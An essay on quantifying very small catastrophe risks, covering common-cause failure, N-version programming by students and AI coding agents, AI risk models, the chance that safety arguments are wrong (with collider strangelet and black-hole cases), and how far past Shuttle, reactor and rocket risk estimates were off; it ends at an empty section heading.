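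Nuclear engineers group components that are especially likely to fail together, usually because they have similar functions, manufacturers, maintenance or surroundings. According to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, experience has shown that an increased potential for common-cause failure often contributes substantially to the risk from a lapse in performance. But the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory have also discussed how uncertainty about grouping components can lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failure. The beta-factor model is also pessimistic if the shared cause would disable only some of the group.

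### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Physically separating pumps can make their failures more independent. In software, the shared cause of failure may be a mistake in reasoning, so in the 1970s engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program. The computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote, so a bug does no harm unless most of the versions go wrong together. The method's promise depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

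*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

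Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to the blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Programmers from different universities still made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared faults with others.

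The published counts also show how much voting would have helped. A single program failed on 702 inputs in a million on average. In a randomly chosen group of three, at least two programs would have failed together on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 1 if failures were independent. Voting would still have been worthwhile, since it would have cut failures by a factor of 19, but an engineer who assumed independence would have expected a factor of more than 600.

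Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing from their result, which concerned one application and programs of at most about 1,000 lines. They did not conclude that N-version programming never works. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the pair complained of inaccurate statements.

One of their suggested explanations is that compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes most easily, leaving behind the mistakes that many people make. If that is right, β rises as programs improve, and a margin based on the β of less reliable programs will be too small for more reliable ones.

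Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with AI in place of the students. They used the original specification, five AI coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes on a million inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same geometrical error, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Programs in different languages and from different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs.

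Voting by groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have dropped to about 0.3. About two thirds of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. The rest failed on 416 inputs on average, and none failed on more than 419. Voting almost eliminated the failures peculiar to one program, including those of one very bad version that had failed more than 10,000 times, but it did not remove the shared error. The AI-written programs were individually more reliable than the students', yet voting helped them less. This is consistent with β rising with reliability, but also with the models having learned the same mistake from similar training data. Two experiments on one small problem can't distinguish between these explanations.

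Butler and Finelli (1991) showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* why it doesn't help engineers to test whether their own versions fail independently. They considered three versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the voting system has about a 1-in-100-million chance of failing in an hour. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. To rule out the higher figures, engineers must show that joint failures are as rare as the whole system's failures must be. This takes as many tests as checking the whole system directly, however reliable each version is alone.

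### Risk models for AI

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, by Murray, Barrett and colleagues, one of the more detailed attempts to estimate the probability of harm from AI. It splits the yearly harm from a type of misuse into four factors: the number of people who attempt it, the number of attempts each makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The probability of success is calculated by multiplying together the probabilities of success at each step an attempt requires.

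Asking experts for the probability of each step given that the previous one has succeeded avoids the simplest mistake about dependence, which is to treat the steps as independent. Suppose that 1 attempt in 10 gets past each of two obstacles. If the obstacles were independent, 1 attempt in 100 would get past both. But the attempts that get past one obstacle probably come from the more skilled groups, and if half of those also get past the other, the right answer is 1 in 20. Conditional probabilities multiply correctly whether or not the steps are independent, but they are difficult to estimate because the experts have to imagine who would be left at each stage.

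Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For one of them, nine human experts gave a best guess for each factor, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers. A computer fitted a distribution to each answer, then repeatedly drew values from the distributions and multiplied them. Each run used values from only one expert, so that an optimist's errors were multiplied together, which the earlier example of two experts showed to be necessary.

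The human experts' estimates of total risk were so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, its mean is at least 2.5 times its median. Multiplying the experts' best guesses would have hidden this skew.

For the other eight attack types, language models playing five invented experts estimated how AI changes the risk. Where both groups judged the same attack, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the humans' but often gave lower estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. They also agreed with one another more than the humans did. Murray and colleagues suggest that the personas may have been too similar. Five personas of one model seem unlikely to make independent errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

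The methodology also leaves out other dependencies. It does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier success should attract more of them. Where attackers have several routes to the same goal, it treats the routes as independent, an assumption that does less harm at an OR gate than at an AND gate. It represents a known shared cause, such as an attacker's skill, as a common factor influencing several steps, but it doesn't use copulas, which can model dependence when the analyst can't name the cause. It also sets to zero the "leak" term, a small probability that analysts normally add for routes they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues say they did this for simplicity and do not claim to have covered every route. The omission may matter little for frequent cyberattacks, but in a model whose other factors multiply to 1 in a billion, a realistic leak term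 could easily be larger than that product. Murray and colleagues advise against using the cyberattack figures directly for decisions, which seems right.

The assumptions about dependence are at least explicit in these models. Touzet and colleagues found that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependence.

The same problem affects developers who plan to keep AI systems safe with several layers of protection. Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme cases in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten layers that each fail 1 time in 10 will all fail at once 1 time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if the layers always fail together. These probabilities differ by a factor of a billion, and the failure rates of the separate layers don't determine where in that range a real system falls.

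Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capability or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses, but with notable differences. One link is easy to see in a common method where an AI model grades the answers of the model being trained, since both may start from the same underlying model and have the same blind spots. The comparison is theoretical and gives no value for β.

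Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer to add a method that fails for different reasons than the others, even if it fails more often. In the beta-factor example, two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000, with a β of 5%, fail together 5.1 times in 100,000. Adding a third that is just as reliable but shares their weakness lowers the rate at which all of them fail to 5.0 in 100,000. Adding one that fails 1 time in 10, but for unrelated reasons, lowers it to 0.5 in 100,000.

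## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An analyst can add terms to a fault tree for shared causes and for routes to disaster that the tree leaves out. But no analysis can fully allow for its own mistakes, because the allowance would need a further argument, which could also be mistaken. Ord and colleagues therefore adjust the stated estimate using a separate, rough judgement of how likely the argument is to be wrong and how dangerous that would be.

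### From the stated estimate to the overall probability

With probability 1 − *x*, the argument is sound, and the probability of catastrophe is the stated estimate, *y*. With probability *x*, the doubt, the argument is wrong, and catastrophe has some other probability, *h*, the risk if wrong. Adding the two cases gives

overall probability = (1 − *x*)*y* + *xh*

In the earlier example of the one-in-a-billion report, *x* and *h* are both 1 in 1,000, so the second term is 1 in a million, about 1,000 times the first. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been wrong. If a report's argument implies that a catastrophe is impossible, *y* is zero, but the overall probability is still *xh*.

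Doubt about the argument could also lower the risk, but Ord and colleagues reply that when *y* is extremely small, practically any other value is higher. Rearranging the formula shows that doubt changes the stated estimate by *x*(*h* − *y*). In the example, doubt lowers the estimate by at most 0.1%, when *h* is zero, but raises it a millionfold if *h* is 1. Their reply therefore succeeds unless there is good reason to think that *h* is no higher than *y*.

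In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly put the chance of an atomic bomb test igniting the atmosphere or the oceans at slightly under three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up and that it was "far, far too large". If Bethe was right, doubt about Compton's figure should have led to a lower estimate.

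Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, draws the same distinction between a model's confidence level and the confidence a person should have in the result. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is broken, in which case the incumbent is equally likely to win or lose. The incumbent's chance of losing is then about 1 in 200, more than five million times the model's estimate. Incumbents do lose elections, so past results give a rough value for *h* in this case.

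### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues split an argument into three parts to estimate *x*. The theory is general background knowledge, such as the law of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case at hand, for instance by choosing which planets to include when predicting an asteroid's path. The calculation produces a number. The theory and model need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's law works for many problems even though physicists have replaced it.

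The argument is sound if all three parts hold, so

1 − *x* = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If the theory has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing, *x* is about 2.1%. Better physics would hardly reduce *x*, because nearly all the chance of error comes from the model and the calculation.

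Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of a failure of theory. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. Nobody yet knew of radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so Kelvin could not have found the mistake by checking his work more carefully.

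The Los Alamos designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test were experts in the physics and knew that the stakes were high, but their model neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, and the actual yield was 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

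NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation error. One piece of software supplied imperial units to another that expected metric ones. Such errors can stay hidden for a long time. A bug in a search routine in the standard Java libraries went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists.

A theory in computer science failed recently. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that any algorithm for a logic problem called 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many other results assumed it or a stronger version. The theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that researchers could not be completely confident in the stronger version, but were unlikely to disprove it soon. An OpenAI model refuted both in October 2026. Results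 that rested on them lost their support but are not necessarily false, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

The practical consequences of this failure may be tiny. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm just tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory. Anyone who had relied on 3-SAT being slow would have had a false premise, but this algorithm would not have harmed them. So *h* can stay close to *y* even when an argument fails completely.

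### How often arguments fail

We cannot estimate *x* from famous failures, because nobody counts the arguments that held up. Ord and colleagues looked for rates instead. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 of the articles in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 62% of retractions were for honest error rather than misconduct, so honest error alone would account for roughly 0.6 to 6 retractions per 1,000 articles.

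Ord and colleagues estimated how often calculations go wrong by looking at hospitals, where arithmetic mistakes can kill. Studies found errors in a median of about 5% of drug administrations, and 15–40% of these errors concerned the dose, so the dose was wrong 1–2% of the time. Risk analysts probably do better, but Ord and colleagues doubted that they do many powers of ten better, and considered 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations a reasonable guess.

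Neither rate applies directly to safety analyses. Papers are retracted only if somebody notices the flaw, so the true rate of serious flaws must be higher. A safety report may have fewer critical readers than an article in a leading journal, and its authors often hope for a particular answer. On the other hand, physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and a team preparing a major experiment can repeat its calculations, which a nurse on a busy ward often can't. Repetition helps less when the analysis is long. At a rate of 1 mistake per 1,000 calculations, an analysis with 30 calculations has about a 3% chance of containing at least one mistake.

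The evidence also counts harmless mistakes alongside those that undermine a conclusion. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying errors. Combining an *x* of 11% with an *h* of 1 in 1,000 would give an overall probability of about 1 in 10,000. But most rounding errors barely change the risk. If only 1 error in 100 undermines the conclusion, the average *h* across all errors is closer to 1 in 100,000, and the overall probability is about 1 in a million. An analyst can define "wrong" broadly or narrowly, as long as *x* and *h* refer to the same set of failures.

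A value of *x* between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 therefore seems plausible for a serious flaw in a single argument that nobody has replicated. These figures do not support a value as low as 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues expect that independent replication and a "red team" of critics could often reduce the error rate by several powers of ten, but they did not measure this.

### The strangelet bound

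Physicists had to make a safety argument of this kind in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State started its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC. Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, but some theories allow for clumps called strangelets that also contain a third. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, and the collider produced one, it might attract atomic nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth.

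Most physicists thought this impossible on theoretical grounds, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied partly on this fact in Brookhaven's own safety study, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. But the comparison is imperfect, because a cosmic ray that hits the Moon would produce a fast-moving strangelet, which is less likely to interact with the matter around it, while two beams that collide head-on could produce a slow one.

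Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and new stars would absorb them and explode. Astronomers know roughly how often stars explode, which limits how often this can happen. From this limit, they calculated that the probability of catastrophe was below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

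Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, *x* would be about 0.3%, which they said would easily overshadow the estimate. At that value of *x*, however, *xh* exceeds 2 in a billion only if *h* is above about 7 in 10 million. The theoretical case against strangelets might keep *h* below that level even if the astronomical argument failed. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent described ways the astronomical argument could fail and noted that they did not affect the theoretical one. But he also warned that the two arguments are not independent, because the astronomical bounds rest on theoretical assumptions.

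Kent criticized at greater length how the physicists interpreted their results. The figure of 2 in a billion is an upper bound, so the true risk could be zero. Neither group said how confident it was in its assumptions, and Kent argued that the bounds mean little without this information. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound, we should expect the collider to destroy the Earth once in that time. An early version of the Brookhaven study described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". These mistakes were in how the physicists explained their numbers, not in the theory, model or calculation, but they would still have misled a reader who relied on the explanation.

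Dar and colleagues' upper bound on the risk comes to 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years. Kent multiplied this by a world population of 6 billion, which gives at most 120 expected deaths, and doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The Brookhaven group withdrew its reassuring remarks after Kent's criticism, but in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

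### A flaw, a correction and a flaw in the correction

About five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out a gap in arguments of this type. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a long history of survival even if such catastrophes were common and the Earth had been lucky. That history is therefore poor evidence of safety.

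The gap mattered less for strangelets than for some other scenarios, because the other planets and many very old stars have survived too, and people could have lived to see most of them destroyed. This evidence can't rule out frequent vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's age. If vacuum decay were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a given place less than once in a billion years. Assuming that such collisions happen in nature at least 1,000 times as often as in accelerators, they put the accelerator risk below 1 in a trillion per year.

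Kent (2005) replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this correction contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving long enough for observers to evolve is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the rate. This seems right for strangelets and asteroids, but it doesn't seem to apply to vacuum decay, which would also stop planets from forming later in the same region. The longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date only for vacuum decay.

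Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000. On the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven study, the factor was only 10, which would weaken the bound from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 10 billion. Kent argued that the original bound would hold only if the chance of those assumptions being correct were small compared with 1 in a trillion. By the formula, this condition is stricter than necessary. If the cautious assumptions are correct, the risk is at most 1 in 10 billion, so a 1% chance that they are correct would only double the bound, to about 2 in a trillion. However, neither paper had argued that the chance was as low as 1%.

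### Three layers against black holes

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might create microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered it with a series of arguments, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

They start from the premise that such black holes should evaporate in about a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a second. Several separate lines of theory lead to this result, which also follows from the basic quantum principle that anything that can decay will.

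If the black holes don't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge at first, because the particles that form them do. Cosmic rays would have been producing the same charged black holes for billions of years, and these would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun. Since both still exist, charged black holes must be harmless. The danger remains only if black holes lose their charge without evaporating, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

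Any neutral black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the Earth and the Sun, while some of the slower ones from a collider might stay behind. Giddings and Mangano calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow. The rate depends on the distance below which gravity becomes stronger than the usual law predicts. If that distance is under about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer than the remaining life of the solar system to do any damage. If it is over about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at every distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

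They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" and gave no probability. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With a stated estimate that small, the overall probability is practically *xh*. If *x* and *h* were both as low as 1 in a million, it would be 1 in a trillion, and changing *y* by a factor of a billion either way would have no practical effect.

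Layering arguments is a good way to reduce *xh*, because each layer limits the risk that remains if the earlier ones are wrong. Ord and colleagues praised the paper for this, but the size of the reduction depends on how independently the layers can fail. Here the later layers share authors and some cosmic-ray data.

Ord and colleagues still thought that the safety report did not settle the question. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, *xh* would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if *x* were as low as 1 in 10,000, *h* would have to be below 0.15%, and they considered it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument. But the layered paper is at least partly such an argument. Their 0.15% limit applies to the risk if every layer fails, and *x*, the chance of that, may be well below 1 in 10,000.

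### Guesses, pencils and lotteries

The formula's most serious weakness is that *h* is close to guesswork, as Ord and colleagues admit. The table shows how much the result depends on *h* when *y* is 1 in a billion and *x* is 1 in 1,000.

| Risk if wrong (*h*) | Overall probability | Multiple of the stated estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
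| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 2 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Ord and colleagues reply that even crude values can change how people read a very small estimate. This is a valid criticism of the estimate, because nobody should believe a figure of 1 in a billion without some reason to think that *h* is below about 1 in a million. But it doesn't establish that the true figure is 1 in a million or any other number, and any margin calculated from the formula is just as uncertain.

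If a guess about *h* can outweigh a careful analysis, the formula might seem to forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, a 2023 paper on AI risk, discusses a similar worry called Pascal's mugging, where someone could block almost any action by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That may be true, but it doesn't resolve cases like the pencil, where the probability is tiny.

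Ord and colleagues answer the objection better by pointing out that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel. The probability therefore gives no reason to choose one action over the other, which is enough to answer the objection even though it doesn't show that the probability is small. The possibilities don't cancel for strangelets, because physicists could describe how a collider might destroy the Earth but had no comparable account of how leaving it switched off would. Kent allows for a partial offset even in that case, since the research might lead to a discovery that saves many lives.

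Ord and colleagues are wrong to add that their method could mislead only if decision theory itself were flawed. Someone who puts in a value of *h* that is a thousand times too high will get a wrong answer even if the theory is sound.

The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take the report's 1 in a billion at face value, and a 10% chance that they are right and the probability is 1 in a million. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 1 in a billion plus 0.1 × 1 in a million, or about 1 in 10 million. That is still 100 times the report's figure, so even a 90% chance that the paper is wrong does not justify using that figure. Kent's critique of other people's errors itself overstated one of the Brookhaven bounds by a factor of two. Kent corrected this only in 2015, though it made no material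 difference to the conclusions.

Lotteries seem to be a counterexample, since people trust their tiny probabilities. If players choose six numbers out of 49, there are 13,983,816 possible combinations, so each has about a 1-in-14-million chance of coming up. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries to show that people can get such small probabilities right, but they don't explain why doubt affects these estimates so little.

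The reason is that *h* equals *y*. Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the machine is biased or that someone has rigged the draw. One combination must still come up, so a fault that makes some combinations more likely makes others less likely. A player who doesn't know which ones the fault favours still has a 1-in-14-million chance, so the correction *x*(*h* − *y*) is zero, however large *x* is. This reasoning applies only to which combination comes up. If the lottery company put the chance of a software error paying the jackpot twice at 1 in 14 million, *h* could be far from *y*, and the figure would deserve as much suspicion as the strangelet bound.

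A novel hazard has no fixed total of this kind to share out, and no record of past events to reveal a mistake. Estimates of asteroid risk are easier to check than those for colliders, but harder than those for lotteries. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million per year for the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid. Nobody has watched one hit the Earth, but smaller asteroids hit more often, and astronomers can compare their number with the same model's predictions. Ord and colleagues recommend this check wherever a model also predicts smaller, more common disasters. It can't be used for strangelets, because the feared chain reaction has no smaller version to count.

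## How far past estimates of rare disasters were off

A few technologies, of which spacecraft and nuclear reactors are the best documented, have had enough disasters to check analysts' predictions. In most of these cases, the true risk seems to have been one to ten times what a thorough analysis gave, or would have given. Some estimates made without a thorough analysis were hundreds of times too low.

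### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and on Columbia in 2003. Benjamin and colleagues list analysts' estimates of the chance of losing the crew on a single flight.

| Year | Estimate per flight | Method |
|---|---:|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Similar, but with more use of data |
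| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk model of limited scope |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar model, unpublished |
| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk models |

If the risk had been 1 in 1,000 per flight, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been under 1%. At 1 in 35, the expected number of losses would have been about four, and a total of two could easily have occurred by chance. The Shuttle's record therefore contradicts the 1982 estimate but not the 1983 one.

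An average over all 135 flights understates the danger of the early ones, because engineers kept changing the vehicle. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, therefore used NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier dates. This put the first flight's risk at 1 in 12. By that standard, the 1983 estimate was about 3 times too low, and the 1982 range was 80 to 800 times too low. The 1 in 12 estimate may be somewhat high, because at that risk per flight the Shuttle would have had only about a 1 in 8 chance of completing the 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster.

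Hamlin found that the risk changed in steps. It barely fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. The redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40%. Later, NASA obeyed a government directive to stop using Freon when applying foam to the external fuel tank, and the risk rose by about 80% because more debris hit the orbiter. The changes after Columbia cut the risk by about 35%.

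Benjamin and colleagues estimated how much of the early risk a careful analyst could have calculated at the time. In Hamlin's results, they replaced the probabilities of the two kinds of failure that had destroyed the Shuttles with the much lower values that analysts assigned after the repairs. This imitates an analyst who has a good model but has never seen the accidents. Just before the Challenger disaster, the actual risk was about 5 times what such an analyst would have reported, and before the 87th flight it was about 3 times.

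Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the rocket boosters could fail in the cold and that foam from the tank could damage the orbiter, but they underrated both hazards, partly because earlier flights had come back safely. The factor of 5 covers only the hazards that the accidents exposed. The true factor was higher if other hazards were just as badly underrated but happened never to destroy a Shuttle, and lower if one of the accidents was bad luck from a rare cause.

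### Nuclear reactors

The *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 was the first full probabilistic analysis of nuclear power plants. It estimated that an American commercial reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melt per year of operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years, and there had been three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate.

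The factor of four depends on which accidents count. Benjamin and colleagues treat the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima as one accident because a single event set them off. Counting each reactor separately gives five meltdowns and a factor of 6.6. Leaving out Chernobyl, because it was a Soviet design and the study concerned American reactors, lowers the factor of four to about 2.7. Benjamin and colleagues also note that the first two accidents happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, which implies ten times the predicted rate, but a period that ends just after an accident will always make the rate look high.

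Of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, only Fukushima came from a type of risk the study had covered. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to diagnose the problem, which the study had not allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses of the time left out. Counting only Fukushima gives one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. On this reading, the study was roughly right about the risks it modelled, and most of its error came from risks it didn't model. Others would say that analysts had underrated Fukushima's risk too, but a single accident is too little evidence to confirm or refute that.

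With so few accidents, luck could also explain much of the gap. If the study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the expected number of accidents would have been 0.75, and the chance of three or more about 4%. Given three accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from slightly below the prediction to about 12 times the prediction.

### Launch vehicles

Rockets fail often enough to give better statistics. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998. Among systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed to reach orbit, compared with a failure rate of 7% over all launches.

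Most of these rockets never had a risk analysis, so we have no stated estimate to compare with the outcome. Benjamin and colleagues inferred the known part of the early risk from how failure rates fell over time. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers built hurriedly early in the Cold War, the early risk from all causes was about 10 times the known part. The ratio was about 3 for the American Atlas, developed under moderate time pressure, and about 1 for Delta. Delta's designers had started from Thor, an older rocket that failed in 5 of its first 10 launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

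These ratios are rough. Benjamin and colleagues calculated the early failure rate from the number of launches it took to produce ten failures, which was 19 for Atlas, and they acknowledge that other methods give significantly different results.

Their fitted curves show the total risk halving about every 40 flights in all four programmes, including the Shuttle. They attribute this to the policy of removing each cause of failure as soon as it appeared. But Hamlin found that the Shuttle improved only after accidents or close attention to a particular hazard, which doesn't fit well with a smooth curve. This suggests that flights reduce risk only to the extent that they expose something to fix.

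### NASA's table of margins

NASA routinely required its projects to hold reserves for cost, schedule and mass, but not for the probability of losing a crew. Its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel questioned this omission in its 2014 report and asked for "a healthy margin" between calculated risk and the acceptable limit. Benjamin and colleagues turned the historical ratios into guidelines for setting that margin.

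| Unmodelled risk, as a multiple of known risk | Kind of system | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 flights or other cycles, with risk that has levelled off | Four launch systems after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New, but with familiar technology, little time pressure and safety as the priority | Delta |
| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure, or heavier pressure and safety as the priority | Atlas, and a hypothetical Shuttle with the improvements made after Columbia |
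| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, cost or schedule at least as important as safety, hierarchical management | Shuttle, with some support from reactors |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, safety well behind cost or schedule, very hierarchical management | Molniya and Soyuz |

The multiples are one less than the ratios because the ratios include the known risk. Delta is an exception. Its ratio of 1 implies no unmodelled risk, but the table lists a multiple above zero as a precaution. Evidence from outside spaceflight gives similar numbers. In one dataset on electrical and aircraft equipment, early failure rates were up to 12 times mature rates. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of 2 to better technology, which leaves a ratio of 6. The same adjustment gives a ratio of 3 for American army equipment. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that unmodelled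 risk is commonly four or five times the known risk when several of the aggravating conditions apply.

They used a multiple because general repairs, such as the clearer control-room instruments introduced after Three Mile Island, reduce unmodelled risk along with known risk. That argument is about how one system changes over time, and doesn't by itself explain why systems with very different risks should share a multiple.

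The table applies only to a known risk that comes from a full analysis and agrees with experience of similar systems. This restriction matters because adding four times the known risk to the 1982 Shuttle estimate of 1 in 1,000 gives only 1 in 200, far below 1 in 12. A margin of five would have been enough for a careful analyst in 1981, but not for the people who relied on engineering judgement.

### Overconfidence in measurements

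Physicists' measurements offer a larger sample of errors than accidents do. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared published values of physical constants with later, better ones. In 1941, for instance, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, with a stated error of 4. The modern value is 299,792, so the real error was four times the stated one. Errors were often larger than the stated uncertainty implied, even though experts were measuring well-defined quantities. One likely reason is that scientists search harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value.

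Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, measured how often large surprises occur in data that included physical measurements and forecasts of population and energy use. He divided each actual error by its stated standard deviation. The frequency of large ratios fell roughly exponentially with size, much more slowly than it would if the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a bell curve, in which case very large ratios would almost never appear. The forecasts did worse than the measurements.

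Suppose each further standard deviation makes an error 2.7 times rarer. Errors of more than three standard deviations then happen 1 time in 20, about 18 times as often as the bell curve's 1 in 370. Errors of more than six happen 1 time in 400, more than a million times as often as the bell curve's 1 in 500 million. For estimates read off the tail of a curve, such as the beam's chance of collapse, this is evidence that the error grows as the estimate shrinks. But a sample of a few thousand errors can't show that the exponential pattern continues down to 1 in a billion. The pattern also may not apply to fault trees, which produce most estimates for reactors and spacecraft.

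### Asking people for very small probabilities

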